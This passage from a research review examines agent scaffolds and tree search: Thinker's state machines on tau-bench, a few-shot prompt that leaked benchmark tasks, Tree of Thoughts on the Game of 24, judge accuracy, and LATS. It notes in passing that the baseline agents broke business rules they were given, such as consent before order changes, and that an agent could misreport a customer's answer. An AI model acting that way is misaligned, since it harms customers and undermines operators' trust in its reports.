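How the rules are written may still matter for smaller models. Hejman (2025), in *Tau² Benchmark*, tested GPT-5-mini on 20 telecom support tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, running each task twice. After he had Claude rewrite the policy as numbered steps, yes-or-no conditions and decision trees with exact tool names, the success rate rose from 55% to 67.5%, which he reports as a 22% boost. That is 27 successful runs out of 40 instead of 22, so chance could easily explain the difference. The direction still fits Anthropic's result, where the rules also helped more as a procedure than as a plain description.

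### Rules as code: the Thinker framework

The strongest evidence against relying on written instructions comes from the retail tasks. *The Art of Tool Interface Design* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Thinker, a scaffold developed at Meta that raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.3% to 82.6% and that of the open model Llama 3.1 405B from 49.6% to 81.9%. The baseline agents had the same rules, but only as text in the prompt.

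Thinker still runs a ReAct-style loop, with no tree search and no separate planner. Its main addition is to turn business rules into state machines, programs that move between a fixed set of states only when certain conditions hold.

One retail rule requires the agent to get the customer's explicit consent before changing an order. In Thinker, the agent's first request to change an order is a dry run. The program checks whether the change is allowed and returns either an error or a draft message asking the customer to confirm. It changes the database only after the agent reports that the customer agreed. This keeps the agent from forgetting to ask, though it could still misreport the customer's answer.

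Another rule requires any address change to come before changes to the items in the order. For this rule, the program adds a question about the address to the draft message. It can also hide the other tools until the agent has identified the customer.

Thinker also lets some tools make their own model calls. Suppose a customer wants a jigsaw with 500 fewer pieces than their last one, the same difficulty and a fancier theme. A separate model call looks up the earlier order and turns the request into a filter: 1,000 pieces, an art or fantasy theme, intermediate difficulty. Ordinary code then applies the filter to the product list, so the main model doesn't have to search the list.

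Wu and colleagues added the components one at a time and averaged five runs at each stage. Each row of the table includes the components from all the rows above it.

| Setup | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 66.4 | 47.8 |
| Simulated customer that follows its script more carefully | 68.3 | 49.6 |
| Several tool calls in one step | 71.7 | 50.6 |
| Tools with their own model call | 71.8 | 60.9 |
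| Better lookup tools | 71.7 | 62.3 |
| Rules as state machines | 80.3 | 77.9 |
| Trimmed and annotated context, small prompt changes | 82.6 | 81.9 |

The state machines made the largest difference for both models, 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.6 for Llama. The tools that make their own model call helped Llama by 10.3 points and GPT-4o by almost nothing, probably because GPT-4o was already better at matching products to requests.

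This is a scaffold, because the program controls which tools the model sees and whether an action takes effect, though Wu and colleagues call it a prompting-only solution because they didn't retrain the model. The baseline already had the rules, so the gain from the state machines comes mostly from enforcing them, which means both models must have broken rules they had been given.

However, someone has to write that code and rewrite it whenever the company changes its rules. Wu and colleagues compared Thinker with the standard policy text, not with a stronger prompt that, like Anthropic's, showed the model how to check each rule. They report no results on held-out tasks, so part of the design may be specific to these 115 tasks. They also corrected ambiguous scripts for some simulated customers, but did so for the baseline too.

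A better model can close much of the same gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is newer than GPT-4o, solved 78.3% of the retail tasks in Anthropic's baseline without Thinker's structure. The two scores are only roughly comparable because of the corrected scripts.

### A prompt that contained test tasks

Worked examples can also inflate a score. τ-bench's official code includes a few-shot agent, whose prompt contains example conversations. When the Princeton team ran it for their leaderboard, they found that the examples included tasks from the benchmark. An agent with that prompt could copy a solution from it, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would handle a new customer's request.

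According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the team noticed this only after finishing its evaluations, when it used language models to read the agents' logs. The team removed the agent's results from the leaderboard in December 2025, according to the changelog on *TAU-bench Airline*. The problem was not apparent from the scores, and the flawed file came with the benchmark, so other researchers may have used it without realizing.

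Putting examples from the test itself in a prompt is never fair, unlike using the matching examples in ALFWorld. Readers can easily check for them when researchers publish the full prompt, as Anthropic did.

### A scaffold with nothing in it

A scaffold's gain can likewise come from something other than its structure, and one way to test this is to run the scaffold empty. In August 2026, Yu, Wu and colleagues ran a system called Recuris empty on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*.

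Recuris keeps a list of the customer's requests and marks one as done only when a tool result confirms it. When the agent drafts a database change, the program holds the call and shows the agent a short written procedure for that type of change. Between tasks, a second model reads the failed runs and proposes edits to the procedures and other parts of the scaffold. Recuris keeps an edit only if it passes a check on separate tasks.

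As a control, Yu and colleagues compared the agent using the scaffold, before it had learned anything, with the same agent alone. They tested four smaller models on 86 to 88 tasks, with four runs per task. The differences were +5.2, −0.3, −0.6 and +0.9 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The intervals extend about five points or more in each direction, so a small benefit remains possible. After learning, one of the four models gained another 10.2 points, and the other three showed no measurable gain.

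The control doesn't cover the strongest models, where it would be most useful. With the finished version of Recuris, Claude Opus 5 went from 72.4% to 87.9% on these retail tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol from 58.3% to 76.1%. On the airline tasks, Opus 5 solved 89.5% without Recuris, which added one percentage point.

Part of the structure can help some models a great deal. In a separate test, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, the mid-sized model on which Yu and colleagues developed the system, solved 58.1% of the retail tasks on its own, 65.6% with all ten procedures permanently in its prompt, and 82.0% with only the list of verified requests. The list made each conversation about 25% longer in tokens, but the cost per solved task fell because far more conversations succeeded.

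These results are consistent if the list mainly helps models that stop too early. In conversations that required a change to the database, Doubao on its own made no change in 42%, compared with 16% with Recuris. It usually found the right information and then stopped before making the change. OpenAI's one-sentence instruction to keep going until the request is resolved targets the same failure, but Yu and colleagues didn't include a prompt like it in their baselines.

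## The Game of 24: Tree of Thoughts against plain prompts

In the Game of 24, unlike in customer service, a player can undo a wrong step without consequence. The player must combine four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13, by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number exactly once. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) used this puzzle as their main test of tree search for language models in *Tree of Thoughts*, and many later papers report scores on the same 100 puzzles.

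### Four choices and an algorithm

Tree of Thoughts treats a problem as a tree in which each node is a partial solution and each branch adds a step. Anyone who applies it to a new task has to make four choices:

- What counts as a thought, meaning one step of the solution. It can be an equation, a word in a crossword or a plan for an essay. It should be small enough for the model to produce several different candidates, and large enough for the judge to tell whether it helps.
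- How the model generates thoughts. It can answer the same prompt several times independently, which suits long thoughts such as plans. For short thoughts, separate answers would often be duplicates, so a single prompt asks for a list of different next steps.
- How the judge scores the states. It can rate each one separately, or compare several and vote for the best.
- Which search to use. Breadth-first search advances several states together, one step at a time. Depth-first search follows the most promising path until it ends or looks hopeless, then goes back and tries another.

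For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues chose equations as thoughts, a prompt that lists candidates, separate ratings of "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and breadth-first search. With $T$ steps and room for $b$ states, the search runs as follows:

1. Start with a set $S_0$ that contains only the problem.
2. At step $t$, ask the model for possible next thoughts from every state in $S_{t-1}$. Each thought, added to its state, makes a new candidate.
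3. Ask the judge for a score $V_t(s)$ for every candidate $s$.
4. Keep the $b$ candidates with the highest scores as $S_t$ and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $t = T$, then have the model write out the answer from the best state.

This version never returns to a state it has discarded. Its protection against a wrong score is that it keeps several states at once.

### One puzzle, step by step

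*Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach* (2024) uses a short prompt, similar to the original Tree of Thoughts prompt, to have the model list possible next steps. Each step combines two of the numbers and replaces them with the result. The prompt includes sample steps for 2, 8, 8 and 14, such as dividing 8 by 2, which leaves 4, 8 and 14.

Suppose the model lists eight first steps for 4, 9, 10 and 13:

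| First step | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | No |
| 4 + 10 = 14 | 9, 13, 14 | No |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | No |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | Yes |

The judge isn't given the last column. It tries a few quick combinations and applies common sense, for example that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to make 24. Yao and colleagues had it rate each candidate three times. If the ratings are good, the five states the search keeps include all four that can still succeed.

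In the second step, the model lists continuations for each of the five states. From 4, 4 and 10 it can subtract 4 from 10, which leaves 4 and 6. The other three good states can also reach 4 and 6 in one move. In the third step the model multiplies 4 by 6 to get 24, and in the final call it writes the answer as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24.

The search makes at most eleven proposal calls, one in the first step and up to five in each of the next two. Scoring takes many more. If each proposal in the first two steps lists eight candidates, and each in the third lists the six possible results of combining two numbers, the judge rates 8 + 40 + 30 = 78 candidates three times each, which takes 234 calls. Davidson and colleagues used a similar count of about 70 nodes, and estimated that the tree uses over 100 times as much computation as a single chain of thought.

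### The 2023 experiment

Yao and colleagues took their test puzzles from a website that sorts 1,362 games by how long people take to solve them. They used games 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard, and ran GPT-4 in May 2023. The direct prompt contained five solved examples, and the chain-of-thought prompt added three intermediate equations to each.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
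| Direct prompt | 7.3% | not reported |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% | not reported |
| Majority vote among 100 chains of thought | 9.0% | not reported |
| Direct answer, then up to ten rounds of refinement | 27% | not reported |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% | $0.13 |
| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49% | $0.47 |
| Tree of Thoughts, one state kept | 45% | not reported |
| Tree of Thoughts, five states kept | 74% | $0.74 |

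Around 60% of the chains of thought had already failed after the first equation. In the example, a chain that begins with 4 + 9 can't succeed. The chain-of-thought prompt gives the model no reason to go back, because its examples show only correct solutions with no abandoned attempts.

Keeping just one state raised the score from 4% to 45%. That version has no alternative branches, so the gain came from listing and rating candidates before choosing. Keeping five states added another 29 points.

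Unlike the tree search, the refinement baseline told GPT-4 when its answer was wrong and asked it to reflect and try again. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that gains from such loops are easily but wrongly credited to the model's self-criticism. In its tests, which included the Game of 24, one comparison repeated the same prompt until a reliable checker accepted the answer. Much of the baseline's 27% may therefore come from having ten tries and a checker.

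### Why a hundred chains solved only half the puzzles

If each chain had an independent 4% chance of solving any puzzle, at least one of 100 chains would succeed on about 98% of puzzles ($1 - 0.96^{100}$). The measured figure was 49% because the puzzles were not equally hard for GPT-4, and many must have had success rates close to zero.

The direct prompt's successes were concentrated on even fewer puzzles. It succeeded more often than chain of thought on average (7.3% against 4.0%), but taking the best of 100 direct answers to each puzzle solved only 33% of the puzzles.

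Sampling more chains would have helped little on puzzles where GPT-4 kept starting with the same wrong equation. A prompt that asks for eight different first steps in one answer avoids this repetition, and that may explain a good part of the tree's advantage. Yao and colleagues didn't test such a prompt without the judge.

The 49% also depends on a perfect checker, since it counts a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 answers was right. Without a checker, a majority vote among 100 chains solved only 9%. Assuming a checker is reasonable for this puzzle, because a few lines of code can confirm that an expression equals 24 and uses the right numbers. The tree search had no such checker and submitted one answer, chosen using GPT-4's own ratings.

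### What the tree cost

The tree cost $0.74 per puzzle, 57% more than the hundred chains. The appendix reports 5,500 generated tokens and 1,400 prompt tokens for the tree, against 6,700 and 2,200 for the chains. These figures can't all be right, because the tree could not cost more while using fewer tokens of both kinds.

The prompt figure for the tree is probably a misprint for about 14,000. At GPT-4's list price at the time, 3 cents per thousand tokens read and 6 cents per thousand written, that figure gives the reported cost of $0.74. It also fits the total of 19,200 tokens that *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) gives for the tree. The tree therefore used about twice as many tokens as the hundred chains, mostly for rereading its own prompts.

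With the same dollar budget, the baseline could have sampled about 157 chains. This would probably not have closed the 25-point gap, since half the puzzles had no correct solution among the first hundred chains.

### Putting the search into one prompt

The experiment had no baseline prompt asking GPT-4 to search within a single answer. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) tested this a few months later, using a prompt with worked examples of depth-first search, which means trying a step, going back if it leads to a dead end, and trying another. The example puzzles did not appear in the test.

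This single prompt solved more puzzles than Tree of Thoughts did when it kept five states. The tree search had a limit of 100 nodes per puzzle, which meant several hundred model calls, while the prompt needed only one. About 7% of the prompt's mistakes were unrelated to the search, such as never stating a final expression.

The external program added less than the 70-point gap between chain of thought and Tree of Thoughts suggests, because an ordinary prompt could bring out much of the same behaviour if its examples included failed attempts.

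Smaller models gain less from this kind of instruction. *StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five prompt styles on 15 open models, with one answer per question. Two of the styles asked for search, one by exploring branches and voting, the other by backtracking. These two helped mainly on hard tasks such as the Game of 24, and only in models with more than 15 billion parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters solved 16.4% of the puzzles with the branching prompt and 15.4% with the backtracking prompt, compared with 17.6% with chain of thought and 24.4% with a prompt that asked for terse symbolic notes. The branching happens within a single answer, so these scores don't measure the full Tree of Thoughts scaffold.

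### Writing and crosswords

Yao and colleagues also tried two tasks without neat arithmetic steps. In the first, GPT-4 had to write four paragraphs, each ending with one of four given random sentences. With Tree of Thoughts, it wrote five plans, voted for the best, wrote five passages from that plan and voted again. GPT-4 also graded the results, giving the chosen passages an average of 7.56 out of 10, against 6.93 when it wrote only one plan and one passage. Some of the authors compared 100 pairs of passages without knowing which method had produced which. They preferred the Tree of Thoughts passage 41 times and the other 21 times, and found the rest similar.

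Tree of Thoughts cost about five times as much here, $0.32 compared with $0.07. GPT-4 scored slightly higher, 7.67, without branching when asked to revise a direct answer up to five times.

The second task was to fill in 20 crosswords of five by five letters, using depth-first search with up to 100 steps. The tree got 60% of the words right, compared with 15.6% for chain of thought, and completed 4 of the 20 crosswords. When the researchers removed backtracking, the tree's share of correct words fell to 20%. This is better evidence for search than the Game of 24 provides, because here the program returned to earlier states and the gain depended on it. However, the judge sometimes abandoned a correct grid because it wrongly treated a rare word such as "agend" as invalid.

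### The same puzzles with newer models

Better models did not improve the simple prompts' results much. In *MDToC*, Ta, Oates and colleagues (2025) gave the 100 puzzles to two newer OpenAI models. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Method | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 3 | 10 |
| Chain of thought | 3 | 9 |
| Five examples | 8 | 18 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 56 | 88 |
| Graph of Thoughts, which can also merge branches | 62 | 90 |
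| MDToC, which checks and repairs each calculation | 75 | 90 |

Tree of Thoughts raised GPT-4o's success rate on the Game of 24 from 9% to 88%, a larger gain than it gave GPT-4 in 2023. It cost about 8 cents per puzzle. MDToC scored two points higher, for 37 cents.

The paper also gives scores for older models, but these add little evidence because Ta and colleagues probably took them from the 2023 paper. The tree scores of 74% for GPT-4 Turbo and 19% for GPT-3.5 equal the 2023 results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the $0.74 cost for GPT-4 Turbo also matches. Another table in Ta and colleagues' paper gives GPT-4 Turbo 79% with the tree.

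The 88% for GPT-4o is also uncertain. Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026), in *Framework of Thoughts*, rebuilt the tree for GPT-4o, trying to stay close to the original, and solved 63% of the same puzzles at about 30 cents each. A gap of 25 points on 100 puzzles is too large to be chance, and it is as large as the tree's lead over best-of-100 in 2023, even though both teams used the same method, model and puzzles. Possible reasons include the choice of prompts, the number of candidates and the way the program reads the answers.

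Fricke and colleagues then used 200 other puzzles to tune settings such as the number of candidates, with a cap on cost, and reached 66%. That is three more puzzles, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Storing the results of repeated calls cut the cost of tuning from $1,224 to $154. Without stored results, solving one puzzle took 13 minutes when the calls ran one after another and 31 seconds when they ran in parallel.

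### Better searches

*Plan of Thoughts* (Liu, 2024) improved the search with a method that spends more effort on promising branches and continues until it finds an answer or runs out of time. GPT-3.5 proposed the steps and GPT-4 Turbo evaluated them. The method solved 89.4% of the puzzles with a limit of one hour each, though it finished most within ten minutes.

In 2023, Yao and colleagues tried a similar pairing in the ordinary tree, with GPT-3.5 proposing steps and GPT-4 judging them, and solved 31% of the games. Swapping the models' roles raised this to 64%, so they concluded that proposing good steps was the bottleneck. Liu's result suggests that a longer search can make up for weak proposals.

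Azarmehr and colleagues asked which search is best in theory. They model a language model as a process that moves at random from one partial solution to the next, while the program may return to any earlier one. They prove that the fastest strategy, on average, keeps only the best partial solution found so far. The program generates one next step from it, keeps the result if it is closer to a full solution, and otherwise discards it and tries again. The resulting tree is one main path with short dead ends branching off it.

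Their example shows why backtracking can matter so much. Suppose a solution takes $n$ steps, each with a 50% chance of leading to a dead end. A program that can return to the last good state needs $2n$ generated steps on average, while each independent attempt succeeds with probability $1/2^n$. For three steps, backtracking takes 6 generated steps on average against 8 full attempts, a modest saving, but for twenty steps it takes 40 generated steps against about a million attempts.

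The proof assumes that the program has the exact distance from each state to a solution. In practice the researchers asked GPT-4 to estimate this distance, and the program sometimes continued from a state that seemed further from a solution, in case the estimates were wrong. On the 100 puzzles the program solved 81% with 15,300 tokens, compared with 74% and 19,200 tokens for Tree of Thoughts. The reduction in tokens is clearer than the gain in accuracy, since a difference of seven puzzles out of 100 could be due to chance.

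Part of the improvement also comes from two simpler features. The program stops as soon as it reaches a solution, whereas the original tree always completes all three steps. It counts a puzzle as solved if either of two runs succeeds, which requires a simple checker.

By late 2025, the method in *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) had solved every puzzle in its test. It works forwards from the four numbers and backwards from 24, and ordinary code matches the two halves without extra model calls.

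### Reasoning models with a plain prompt

Reasoning models can try a combination, reject it and start again within one answer, so they should need the external tree less. The first of them did better than GPT-4o's 9% but still failed many puzzles. *PEA* (2025) used the 100 puzzles on which Tree of Thoughts had done worst, and OpenAI's o1 solved 60 of them with a chain-of-thought prompt.

In *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), o1 solved 73% of an easier set of problems and 27% of a harder one. It made no arithmetic mistakes, but it often failed to find a solution and wrongly concluded that none existed. Three other reasoning models, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3, did not do considerably better on the harder set. Some models reasoned at length until they crashed or gave up.

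These figures come from different sets of puzzles, so they can't be used to rank o1 against GPT-4o with tree search. They also date from early 2025, when reasoning models were new, so they are weak evidence of what a plain prompt achieves with a model from late 2026.

Tools also matter, because a program can try every combination. *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) therefore told three models not to write code, and had to switch off ChatGPT's coding tools to enforce this.

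### When training puts the search into the model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, offers the clearest comparison between a model that learned to search in its reasoning and one that answers many times. DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers and the right format, with no examples of how to reason. During training, its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its steps and tried other approaches. Its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

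DeepSeek compared the finished model, R1, with GPT-4o on problems from 93 mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% using 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% using 711 tokens per problem. Taking a majority vote among 16 GPT-4o answers barely improved its score, although those answers total about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 used. On AIME 2024, a vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o from 9.3% to 13.4%, while a single answer from R1 scored 79.8%.

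The researchers explain that independent answers can't build on one another. This is also why a hundred separate chains of thought did poorly on the Game of 24. In one long chain of thought, the model can use what it has already ruled out, much as in tree search, and it decides for itself when to go back.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Majority voting makes poor use of extra tokens when most answers are wrong, and DeepSeek didn't try GPT-4o with a tree or a reliable checker. GPT-4o and R1 also differ in much more than their training to reason. A closer comparison in the same paper is with DeepSeek-V3, which starts from the same base model as R1 but has no reasoning mode. It scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, about 40 points below R1. R1's gain is still large, and it didn't come from a program around the model.

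Repeated attempts still helped R1. Voting raised its AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%, and at least one of 64 attempts was right on 90.0% of the problems. But worked examples consistently worsened its performance, so DeepSeek recommends describing the problem directly and stating the output format.

### What carries over to other tasks

The Game of 24 suits tree search unusually well. It has 36 possible first steps, then 18 second steps and 6 third steps, or 3,888 sequences in all. A simple program can test them all in a fraction of a second. The method in *PEA* enumerates the possible expressions and checks each one, and it solved all 100 of the paper's hard puzzles with every model tested.

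Most of these states are also easy to discard. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) measured this with a technique from classical planning, which drops a state unless it contains a small combination of facts that the search hasn't seen before. On average, the technique could discard 88.2% of the states, and no puzzle required combinations of more than three facts. The researchers argue that many language-based reasoning problems have this simple structure, but the measurement covers only the Game of 24.

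Judging is also easy, at least near the end, when two numbers are left and only six results are possible. Few real tasks offer such clear partial results, and how well tree search works with a less accurate judge is a separate question.

The tree adds little where a plain chain of thought already works. Yao and colleagues tested a general version on 100 school mathematics problems and 100 questions that require several facts. The tree scored 90% on the mathematics problems, against 86% for chain of thought, and 83% on the questions, against 82%. The model's main limitation on the questions was missing knowledge, which search can't supply. They recommend the tree only for tasks where chain of thought struggles.

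The biggest difference between the Game of 24 and agent tasks is that a step in the game is only a thought. Arithmetic determines the result of 13 − 9, so the model can explore that branch without doing anything. An agent on a website often has to click a button to learn what it does. R1's internal search has the same limit, since a model can only explore in its reasoning what it can predict without acting.

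## How accurate the judge must be for tree search to pay

Judging is easy near the end of a Game of 24 puzzle, but on most tasks the judge has to estimate whether a half-finished solution will work out, and it is often wrong. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurate the judge must be for tree search to outperform a simpler method, by varying the judge's accuracy and keeping the rest of the agent fixed.

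### Generator, judge and search method

Chen and colleagues divide an agent into three parts. The generator proposes complete or partial solutions. The judge, which they call a discriminator, scores them. The search method determines when to call the other two and which solution to return.

The generator was always CodeLlama-13B, an open model for writing code, and it sampled five candidates at a time. The researchers compared three search methods:

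- Re-ranking samples several complete programs, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n with a judge.
- Iterative correction also starts from complete programs, but it has the generator revise the best one for up to ten rounds. It stops early if the score exceeds 0.99 or if three rounds in a row bring no improvement.
- Tree search builds the program piece by piece, where a piece is one clause of a database query or one line of Python. It takes the partial program with the highest score, generates several possible next pieces, and has the generator complete the program from each of them. The judge scores the completed programs, and each piece receives the best score among its completions.

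Scoring the partial programs directly would have been much faster, but the models struggled to judge them in an early trial.

The researchers tested agents on two kinds of task. The first was text-to-SQL, in which the agent turns an English question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The questions came from two benchmarks, 400 from Spider and 300 from the harder Bird. The second was solving 500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark by writing short Python programs.

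### Judges of a chosen accuracy

To control the judge's accuracy, Chen and colleagues built simulated judges that had access to the correct answers. For each program, the judge computed a true score $s$ between 0 and 1. In mathematics the score depended on whether the program's answer was right, and in SQL on how much of the first five rows of its output matched the correct result. The judge then returned $s$ with probability $\tau$ and the opposite score, $1-s$, otherwise.

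A judge with $\tau = 0.9$ therefore returns the true score 90% of the time. If ties are broken at random, it also ranks a correct program above a wrong one 90% of the time, so $\tau$ can be compared with a real judge's accuracy on such pairs.

Re-ranking improved steadily as the judge became more accurate. Tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction at every accuracy up to 80%, then improved sharply at 90% and began to beat them. Iterative correction usually did no better than re-ranking until the judge was perfect. On the SQL tasks, the judge had to be about 80% accurate before the agents beat greedy generation, in which the generator writes a single program by always picking the most likely next word.

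Tree search starts to outperform re-ranking when the judge's accuracy is somewhere between 80% and 90%, which Chen and colleagues summarise as a requirement of at least 90%. Even with a perfect judge, the gains were modest. Tree search solved 76.2% of the Spider questions, compared with 71.0% for re-ranking. On Bird, it solved 29.3%, compared with 27.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

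### Why errors compound

Re-ranking relies on the judge once, while tree search relies on it at every step. If the judge picks the right option 90% of the time, an agent that makes three choices in a row gets them all right with probability $0.9^3 = 0.73$. At 70%, the probability is $0.7^3 = 0.34$. For ten choices, the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.03.

This understates the problem when there are more than two options, because the accuracies in the experiment are for choosing between two. If only one of five candidates is right, a simulated judge with $\tau = 0.9$ puts it first about 75% of the time, and one with $\tau = 0.7$ about 40% of the time. The chance of three right choices in a row falls to 42% and 7%, respectively.

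A real search can do better than these figures because it keeps alternatives and can return to them, but it returns only if the judge eventually gives the bad branch a low score. Chen and colleagues observed that when a wrong partial program received a high score, the search stayed on it and explored little else.

### How accurate real models were

The researchers then replaced the simulated judges with language models. They asked each model whether a program was correct for the given question, and scored the program by the probability that the model's next word would be "Yes". They measured accuracy on pairs of one correct and one wrong program, where guessing gives 50%.

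| Judge | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2 | 49.4 | 62.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0 | 64.3 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5 | 76.2 | 93.8 |
| CodeLlama-13B, with execution results | 83.6 | 79.6 | 70.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with execution results | 90.0 | 89.2 | 76.5 |

On Bird, CodeLlama was no better than chance at picking the correct SQL query from a pair. In half of a sample of 50 pairs it got wrong, it had preferred a query that could not run. Running every program first, scoring those that failed as zero, and showing the judge the output of the others raised accuracy on the SQL tasks by 19 to 30 points, more than training CodeLlama as a judge did.

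These checks don't require the correct answer, so an agent in ordinary use could run them too. The table below shows the share of Spider questions the whole agent then solved. Greedy generation solved 62.3%.

| Judge | Accuracy on pairs | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0 | 58.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with execution results | 90.0 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
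| CodeLlama-13B trained as a judge, with execution results | 88.5 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Perfect simulated judge | 100 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 |

When the judge saw only the program, re-ranking, iterative correction and tree search all did worse than greedy generation, which writes one query and submits it. When the judge also saw execution results, all three did better than greedy generation. However, no real judge gave tree search or iterative correction a statistically significant lead over re-ranking on any task.

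With execution results, GPT-3.5 reached 90% accuracy as a judge on Spider, but tree search still didn't beat re-ranking. One likely reason is that the 90% was measured on a fixed set of programs, while tree search keeps generating new ones and favours those the judge rates highly, so it tends to find programs that the judge overrates. Tree search missed 28 Spider questions that re-ranking solved. In 17 of them, the judge had preferred a wrong program, and in the other 11, the search stopped before it found a correct one. Iterative correction had the same weakness. It missed 37 questions that re-ranking solved, and in 15 of them it had already found the correct program but replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

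Tree search was also slower than re-ranking, taking 263 to 405 seconds per question on Bird compared with 16 to 24. Chen and colleagues put the slowdown at 10 to 20 times or more, mainly because tree search completes many programs to score one piece.

The full runs excluded GPT-4 Turbo because of its cost, although its 93.8% accuracy on the mathematics problems was above the 90% threshold. The experiment therefore doesn't show what tree search achieves with a judge much stronger than the generator. It also covers only one small generator and programs of a few lines. The exact threshold may not apply to other agents, but any tree search with a judge should still be tested against re-ranking with the same judge.

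### Language Agent Tree Search, step by step

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATS, the best-known tree search for agents that act in an environment. LATS adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs made famous. That method estimates how good a move is by playing on from it many times and averaging the results.

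In LATS, each node of the tree is a ReAct history: the task, the thoughts and actions so far, and what the environment returned. Suppose the question is which of two film directors was born first, and the agent can search Wikipedia. One pass of LATS then has six steps:

1. Selection. Starting from the question, the program moves down the tree to a node that has no branches yet. At each level it picks the child $s$ of the parent $p$ with the highest value of
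$$\text{UCT}(s) = V(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}.$$
Here $V(s)$ is the current estimate of how good the node is, $N$ counts visits, and the weight $w$ sets how much to favour rarely visited nodes.
2. Expansion. The model proposes several next actions from that node, five in the main experiments, such as a search for either director. The program carries out each one, and each result becomes part of a new node.
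3. Evaluation. The model scores each new node. LATS averages this score with a second one based on how often the model proposed the same action, on the theory that frequent proposals are more often right.
4. Simulation. The program continues from the best new node, expanding and scoring at each level, until the agent submits an answer.
5. Backing up. The program updates every node on the path with the outcome $r$. The count $N$ goes up by one, and the value becomes the new average, $V = \big(V_{\text{old}}(N-1) + r\big)/N$.
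6. Reflection. If the answer was wrong, the model writes a short account of what went wrong and what to try instead. Later passes include this text in their prompts.

For example, take $w = 1$ and a parent with ten visits. One child has a value of 0.7 after eight visits, and the other has a value of 0.5 after two. The formula gives 1.24 for the first and 1.57 for the second, so the program tries the second despite its lower value, because it has fewer visits. If a node has a value of 0.6 after four visits and the next attempt through it fails, its value drops to 0.48.

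The Game of 24 search permanently discarded any branch that scored badly. LATS corrects some of the judge's errors because the outcomes of finished attempts gradually outweigh the initial scores. How much this helps depends on where the outcomes come from.

### The answer key in the HotpotQA test

Zhou and colleagues tested LATS with GPT-3.5 on 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. The methods that sample repeatedly could make up to 50 attempts per question.

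| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| ReAct, one attempt | 32% |
| ReAct, best of 50 | 38% |
| Tree of Thoughts with ReAct steps | 39% |
| Reflexion, which retries after analysing its failures | 51% |
| LATS | 63% |

The score for Tree of Thoughts may be too low. Another table in the paper gives 49% for the same method with 50 attempts and 39% with 30, so the main comparison may have used the 30-attempt search.

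In this test, the environment told the agent whether each submitted answer was correct. Zhou and colleagues call this an oracle setup and note that earlier work on ReAct and Reflexion also used it. LATS stopped as soon as an answer was right. Its 63% is therefore the share of questions for which it found the correct answer within 50 attempts, using feedback that isn't available when someone asks a chatbot a question.

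The baselines had the same feedback, so the comparison still provides some evidence about search. Repeating ReAct added little, and even 250 attempts reached only 42%, probably because GPT-3.5 kept giving the same wrong answers. LATS did much better because it used the failures to guide the next attempt. However, the final judge in this experiment was perfect, which is the condition under which Chen and colleagues found that search helps, so the result can't show that search works with a judge that makes mistakes.

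The model's own scores still mattered for choosing among unfinished attempts. When Zhou and colleagues removed them, LATS fell to 37%, about the level of repeated ReAct. It scored 58% without reflection and 42% with depth-first search in place of Monte Carlo tree search.

The LATS programming test is better evidence because the search had no access to the correct answers. GPT-3.5 attempted HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. The model wrote its own tests to guide the search, and the real tests were used only to score the final program. LATS solved 83.8% of the problems, compared with 68.1% for Reflexion and 56.9% for ReAct. With GPT-4, its lead over Reflexion was smaller, at 92.7% to 91.0%, or about three problems.

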